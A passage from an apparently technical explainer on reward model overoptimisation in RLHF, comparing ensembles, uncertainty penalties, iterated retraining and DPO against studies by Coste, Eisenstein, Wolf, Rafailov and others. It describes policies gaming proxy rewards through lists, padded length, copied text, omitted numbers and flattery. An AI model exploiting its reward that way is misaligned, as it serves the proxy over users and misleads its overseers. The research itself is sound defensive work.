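| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The mean favours response B, while the other two rules favour A. These cautious rules are right if the fifth model's low score for B reflects a real flaw, but they reject a good response if that score is wrong.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxies that were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The team also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement.

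In best-of-N sampling with proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 responses per prompt when the ensemble used the lowest of its members' scores or penalised the variance among them. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

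In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and performance suffered significantly. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the variance penalty kept the policy away from responses that only some of the proxies overrated.

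These proxies had trained for five epochs, and in the noisy version their labels were often wrong. They may have memorised different errors, and an ensemble is best at reducing errors that its members don't share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles trained on human preferences and found more persistent problems. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

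All 25 reward models of a given size had similar held-out accuracy, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. When one reward model selected a response, others with the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower.

For Reddit summaries, best-of-N sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles that averaged their members' scores did better, winning 87.3% of the time when the members shared pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered little, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with separate pretraining overoptimised least often. A judge that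 had not been trained on the same preference data detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model did.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. If one model scored every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, its score would always be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulled the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

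### Errors that every member shares

Even when their members were pretrained separately, the ensembles failed to prevent several exploits. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained much longer passages copied from the posts. When the team trained a policy to write factually consistent news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

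The ensemble members agreed on these exploits because they had learned the same shortcuts from the same comparisons, despite their different random seeds. Shared pretraining also causes common errors, because the members start with the same internal representations of text. Members' scores tend to disagree on close calls between familiar responses. On responses far from the training data, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can then be mistaken for a sign that the scores are reliable.

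In the earlier example of two reward models with partly shared errors, quality had a variance of 1 and the shared and separate errors each had a variance of 0.5, so half of the apparent gain was real. Averaging five such models cuts the variance of their separate errors to 0.1 and raises the real share to 62.5%. Adding more models cannot raise it above 67%, because the shared errors remain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for policies trained with a KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true quality approaches what the models' average judgement would produce, including any bias they share.

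### Penalising uncertainty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula:

cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

A smaller β gives more weight to low scores. For response B in the table, the formula gives 2.8 with β = 10, which is near the mean, 0.6 with β = 1, and −0.8 with β = 0.1, which is near the minimum. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula's result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β here as in the KL penalty, which leaves one fewer setting to tune.

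The variance penalty can produce implausible scores when the reward models' scores are not normally distributed. With β = 0.1, it would give response B a score of −17, although no reward model scored it below −1. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. The penalty helps only if the models disagree more where they are more wrong. The paper is theoretical and does not test this.

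Running an ensemble of reward models takes extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) avoids this by estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts the idea to best-of-N sampling. It subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, designed to be small for the policy's typical responses and large for unusual ones. This could lower the scores of unfamiliar responses that every member of an ensemble overrates, but it could also penalise responses that are unusual because they are very good.

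### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can collect on-policy comparisons in batches, then retrain the reward model and optimise the policy against it again after each batch. If the policy has found an exploit, labellers then see examples of it and can rank them lower.

Gao and colleagues used their 2022 formula to predict the benefit. Let d be the square root of the total KL divergence, divided equally among k rounds. If the formula's coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, retraining raises the final gold score by

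β × d × log k,

where β is the formula's overoptimisation coefficient, not the strength of a KL penalty. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Retraining does not recover the part of the gain lost to ordinary noise in the scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. They varied three design choices and ran most versions with eight random seeds.

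The reward model could train on comparisons from the latest round only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything collected so far. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. All three options need the same number of labels, so discarding old comparisons saves only some reward model training.

Training the reward model on only the latest round of comparisons still helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even when the reward model had again trained on only 1,000 comparisons. This version had only four seeds, but it supports the finding from Anthropic's equal-size experiment that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. The team did not compare four rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons, so it remains unclear how much splitting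 a fixed labelling budget into rounds helps.

The policy could train against the newest reward model, the mean or minimum score across the models from every round, or a single model made by averaging those models' weights. With the small reward models, averaging scores or weights brought no significant improvement over using the newest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, results from using the mean or minimum score improved substantially and by the fourth round came close to those from training on all the data.

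The most reliable way to start each round was to restart from the original supervised policy, as Anthropic had done in 2022. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. These policies overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Their responses had also become less varied, which left less room for improvement.

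A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. Performance improved steadily on average, more so with larger reward models, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting the policy each round probably works well because the new reward model can learn from the old policy's exploits without the new policy having to unlearn them, but it means repeating earlier training every round.

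Gains slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every setup the team tried. The proxy's scores still diverged from the gold model's once the policy's responses had moved far from those in the latest comparisons.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by treating the policy's own probabilities as scores:

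implied score = β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting policy).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, calculated from the difference between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Training never rewards the policy for finding responses that a fixed reward model overrates, so one might expect DPO to prevent overoptimisation.

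In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. IPO pushes the gap between implied scores towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

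For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a weak KL constraint, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of an epoch, so limiting training to one epoch did not prevent the decline. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was the most robust, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation.

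Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores was clearly related to the win rate, so a developer has to generate responses and have them judged to find the best stopping point. Penalising length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline partly to responses that the loss does not constrain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the starting policy gives the first two equal probability. The data compare those two responses twice, and each wins once. The loss is lowest when the policy still gives them equal probability, so it is the same whether the three probabilities are 50%, 50% and 0%, or 1%, 1% and 98%. In the second case, the policy almost always gives a response that nobody has judged.

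The team also trained a small network on a single preference pair in a simple decision problem. With all three losses, the network made both sequences in the pair less likely and shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. A separate reward model can also misjudge unseen responses, but reinforcement learning at least scores the responses that the policy starts to produce, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset does not.

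Later results are consistent with this. In 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that DPO also fell well short of the best attainable score at a given divergence. They scored DPO with a reward model that it does not use in training, so some shortfall was likely. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, IPO greatly outperformed DPO on random pairs, which could also partly reflect less overoptimisation by IPO. Rafailov and colleagues point to other studies in which adding comparisons from the current policy improved direct methods, much as retraining improves a reward model.

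### Costs and effects on errors

| Defence | Extra labels | Extra computation | What happens to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Some, to choose the penalty or stopping point | Little | They remain, but the policy has less room to exploit them |
| Gradient regularisation | Some, to choose its strength | About one more gradient calculation per update | They remain, but training avoids sharp peaks in the score |
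| Ensemble with shared pretraining | None for training | Training and running about five reward models | Some separate errors cancel |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | None for training | Also pretraining every member | More errors cancel, but those learned from the shared data remain |
| Retraining in rounds | New comparisons every round | Training the reward model and policy every round | New labels can correct errors that the policy has exposed |
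| DPO and similar methods | None for training | Less than reinforcement learning | Errors become part of the policy |

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage but "does not repair the proxy itself". Gradient regularisation has the same limitation. Ensembles correct part of the reward model's score without new labels, and they need relatively little compute when the members share pretraining. Pretraining each member separately would take a great deal of compute at the size of current models.

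Retraining is the only defence in the table that adds human judgements of the policy's current outputs. It is therefore the most direct repair, but it usually needs the most labels. It works only if labellers recognise the exploit, so it cannot correct a reward model that favours flattery or confident falsehoods when the labellers prefer them too.
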